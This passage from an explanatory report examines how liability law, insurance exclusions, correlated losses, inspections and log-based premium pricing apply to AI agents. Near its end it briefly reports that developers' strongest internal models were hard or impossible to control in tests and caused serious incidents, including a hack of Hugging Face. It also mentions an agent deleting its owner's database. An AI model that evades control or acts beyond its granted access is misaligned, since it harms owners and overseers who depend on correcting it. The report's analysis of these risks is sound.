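The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for consumers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract.

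However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of property or data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Financial loss alone does not qualify.

| Loss caused by an AI system | AB 316 in California | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A company's customer database | Removes the autonomy defence, but contract limits still apply | Excluded, because the data are professional |
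| A company's lost sales | Removes the autonomy defence, but negligence law often bars the claim | Excluded |
| A traveller's overpaid fare | Removes the autonomy defence if the traveller has a valid claim | Excluded, because the loss is purely financial |
| A person's family photographs | Removes the autonomy defence if the person has a valid claim | Covered if a defect destroyed the files |
| A physical injury | Removes the autonomy defence if the person has a valid claim | Covered if a defect caused the injury |

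Both laws leave the first two losses, which are the most likely to worry a business, mainly to contracts and to other national or state law. The directive also mostly targets product makers, so it gives a business that only uses someone else's agent little extra reason to check the agent's work.

### Unpriced cover and new exclusions

A business that cannot recover its loss from a supplier may turn to its insurer. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that never mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. For example, an insurer may have to pay for an agent's mistake under a policy for professional mistakes, although it never asked about agents or charged for covering them.

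Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and gains if businesses come to see their existing cover as inadequate. Many of the other authors work for insurers or brokers, which makes their evidence that insurers are poorly informed more persuasive, because it reflects badly on their own industry. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

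Silent cover weakens the link between risk and price. A firm that checks its agents carefully may pay the same premium as one that doesn't, so the checking saves it no money on insurance.

Insurers have begun to refuse cover for generative AI instead of pricing the risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, introduced forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The standard wording defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content, so the same exclusion could apply to a tool that drafts slogans and to an agent that moves money.

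An exclusion raises ℓ for a firm that can pay for the harm, because the firm can no longer pass the cost to its insurer. If the firm cannot pay, the exclusion leaves the victim without compensation.

### When one fault causes thousands of claims

Insurers can usually rely on unrelated losses to average out. Losses from AI agents could be related, because three suppliers provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A fault in one model, or a court ruling that widened liability, could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

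Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies and claims normally average $1,000 per policy, or $10 million a year. Each year there is also a 1% chance that a shared fault raises the average to $100,000, for a total of $1 billion. Expected claims come to about $20 million a year. If premiums only covered that amount, the insurer would need 50 years of them to pay for one bad year.

Selling more policies does not solve this. If q is the chance of a shared failure, and a and A are the average claims in normal and bad years, the standard deviation of the average claim cannot fall below

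(A − a)√(q(1 − q))

which is about $9,850 in this example, however many policies the insurer sells. The formula follows from one that Xu and colleagues use to argue for policy limits, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or public support.

Businesses can reduce the danger by keeping a second supplier's model ready, and Trout and colleagues report that most application developers do. A backup helps when a model stops working, but less when the model keeps running but gives bad answers, because people may not realise they need to switch.

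For now, insurers keep coverage limits low and exclude large failures at the companies that supply the models. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions until insurers can estimate the risk. A business may therefore be uninsured against the kind of failure it is least able to prevent. The insurer needs detailed logs to prove that a loss came from the supplier's model rather than from how the business used it.

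### Why insurers would need to inspect agents

Insurance can reduce the checking that liability encourages, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the verification example, a firm that pays for all the harm leaves a tenth of its work unverified. If it buys a policy that covers 80% of every loss for a fixed premium, it leaves half unverified, and with full cover it would stop checking.

An insurer can restore the incentive by inspecting the firm and charging less if the firm verifies more. Trout and colleagues want insurers to require audits, realistic performance tests and attempts by specialists to make the agent misbehave, and to repeat these checks as the system changes. They estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so an annual questionnaire would soon be out of date.

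The available audit standards differ greatly in how much they require. AIUC-1, which AIUC maintains, prescribes safeguards against hallucination and requires an agent to pass third-party tests. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention hallucination and leaves organisations to define their own verification measures. An insurer learns more from specific tests, but developers can train an agent to pass them. The company that writes the tests also has a commercial interest in their adoption, which Trout and colleagues disclose.

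Some historical evidence supports inspections. In the 1970s, rising premiums led malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists to begin pooling confidential claims and studying what had gone wrong. Insurers later cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who followed the resulting advice, and deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s. Better equipment and training also contributed to the decline.

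Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Insurers did not share their data and were slow to agree on basic requirements such as a second login step. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average data breach. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits. An insurer can reduce the claims it pays by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove.

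### Pricing an agent's work from its log

Xu and colleagues propose basing the premium for each task on the customer, the task, and the agent's actions. The same command to overwrite a file may be harmless in a test and ruinous at a bank, so a single price per AI product would misprice the risk for almost every customer.

A program sorts the actions in the agent's log, or trace, into types such as reading, writing, deleting and making payments. It then scores each action on five features: how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly an investigator could attribute a loss to it. The program multiplies the other scores by the irreversibility score, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. It combines the average score with the scores of the riskiest actions and converts the result into a probability p that the task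 leads to a claim.

The expected payment is

p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), M)]

Here S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible that the customer pays first, and M is the policy limit. The customer also bears a share ρ of the remaining loss, and v is a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss. E is the expected value.

Suppose that a task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $60,000 loss, the deductible is $10,000 and the limit is $40,000. If v is 0.9 and the customer keeps 10%, the insurer pays $32,400 when the loss happens, so its expected payment is $32.40. The premium adds a percentage for costs and a charge for extreme losses:

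premium = (1 + θ) × expected payment + λ × average payment in the worst 5% of cases

With θ at 0.2 and λ at 0.3, the first part is about $39. Only one in 50 of the worst 5% of cases involves a claim, so the average payment across those cases is $648 and the second part is about $194. The total of $233 is seven times the expected payment. At that price, a business might reasonably decide that the agent is not worth using, or pay a person to approve the risky step.

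Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. Its average pricing error was $569 per task, compared with $17,700 when each product had a single price. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by as much as $55,000. In a real market, the low-risk customers would leave, and the price would have to rise for everyone who stayed.

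Better prices did not prevent any losses, so the researchers also used the scores to decide which tasks a person should review before the agent acted. In a test on 1,000 real logs from coding agents, with simulated customers and losses, this method cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. It required review of 18.8% of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers that gave similar protection required review of 51.3%.

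These results show that the method is consistent with its own assumptions, but they don't show that its prices are right. There was no history of closed claims for AI agents, so the researchers calculated the "true" losses with rules that use the same logs and customer details as the price. In an expert audit, 295 of 300 labels were accepted unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the labelling rules and not the size of the losses. The underlying risk score was also only moderately good at predicting which coding tasks would fail. It rated a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

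Accurate prices did not reliably keep the simulated insurer solvent. Even with a very heavy charge for extreme losses (λ = 1), premiums covered claims and administration only 79.8% of the time, and fewer customers bought the insurance. Xu and colleagues limit the pricing method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions. An agent that sets its own goals has no comparable history to price from.

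### Policies on sale in late 2026

Businesses can already insure against some AI risks. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) lists Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL as sellers of policies for risks such as hallucination, poor model performance and copyright infringement. Trout and colleagues estimate that specialised AI policies cover at most $50 million and that the largest businesses will need 10 to 100 times as much.

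Other insurers have added AI cover to existing products. In September 2026 Beazley confirmed that its cyber policies apply when AI contributes to an attack or loss, according to Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026). CFC then added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, as McGee (2026) reported in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*.

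The exclusions that Trout and colleagues describe apply mainly to general liability policies. This largely explains why Claims Journal found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. A firm could therefore lose cover for harm to other people but keep it for attacks on its own computers.

Most cyber policies pay after a security event, such as a break-in, so they may not cover a loss that an agent causes while using access its owner deliberately gave it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, the head of Armilla, told Reuters, in the story that Claims Journal carried, that the harder cases have "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use". He has a commercial interest, since he sells a product for such cases, but his description fits a case where a company's own agent deletes a database.

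A single failure may involve several policies. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM with four scenarios: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an important AI supplier. The report says that each would involve different policies but does not name them. In November 2026, Chris Jones, chief executive of the International Underwriting Association, wrote about gaps in existing cover (Jones, 2026, *How AI is testing insurance cover and claims handling*).

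Evidence of claims paid is much harder to find than evidence of policies sold. Claims Journal reported in August that insurers had relatively little claims data on losses caused by AI. Some may have paid such claims under ordinary policies without recording that an agent was involved. Until insurers publish claims or disputes reach court, a buyer cannot know how an insurer will interpret words such as "hallucination" after an expensive mistake.

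### Harms beyond the reach of lawsuits and insurance

Liability insurance covers what a firm legally owes, so it has no effect where nobody sues. If wrong answers cost a million people $2 each, the total harm is $2 million, but no individual has a reason to sue. Trout and colleagues leave diffuse harms to society out of the data they want insurers to collect, because harms that nobody can litigate are not insurable. Class actions and state lawsuits can combine small losses, as Rhode Island is attempting in its case over scam ads on Meta's platforms. Someone must still notice the harm and trace it to a company, which is difficult if victims never learn that an answer was wrong.

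At the other extreme, the harm can exceed everything the firm owns. A company with $10 million in assets that causes $1 billion of damage can pay at most 1% of it, however much it legally owes. With $50 million of mandatory insurance, it could pay 6%. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. They suggest a fund shared by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government support. Government support would compensate victims, but without strict conditions it would also weaken the developers' incentive to be careful.

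For losses this large, rules that apply before the damage are more promising than compensation afterwards. The market access rule for brokers is one example, although Knight Capital's failure shows that such rules also need enforcement.

Liability can also prevent deployments that do more good than harm. Suppose an agent earns its owner $100, gives customers $300 worth of faster service that the owner cannot charge for, and causes $200 of harm. The net benefit is $200, but an owner who has to pay for all the harm loses $100 and will not use the agent. The problem is worse if firms cannot predict what courts will decide, because a cautious firm may prepare for more liability than it will ever face.

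AIUC has estimated that weak insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion in output over ten years. The estimate starts from an International Monetary Fund forecast of AI's gains and assumes how much insurance would change the country's AI readiness score. It shows how much would be at stake if that assumption were right but provides no evidence for it.

### Holding back the strongest models

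Developers can also withhold a model when they cannot price its risk. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. According to Trout and colleagues, the company wanted to give defenders time to repair their systems. Anthropic gave up some immediate sales because of harm that would have fallen largely on others, which is evidence that firms do not always ignore such harm when they stand to gain.

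*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that by November many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some people wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

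The risk weighed heavily in the discussion, even though nobody had a reliable loss rate to compare with the models' measured abilities. But Mills describes a debate rather than a decision, and relies on anonymous sources, some of whom feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI told her it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

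Unlike most businesses that deploy AI, these developers test for dangerous behaviour, employ specialists to study it, and could face regulation or public anger after a disaster. A retailer deciding whether to install a chatbot has fewer specialists and expects smaller, less visible errors. The developers' caution about catastrophes therefore does not imply that ordinary firms will be cautious about mistaken refunds.

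Withholding a model also leaves some of the risk in place. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and she reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research still has to verify the model's work, and outsiders have less chance to find the faults. Mills describes a compromise in which developers offer customers products for business, science and mathematics that draw on a powerful model without giving them full access to it.
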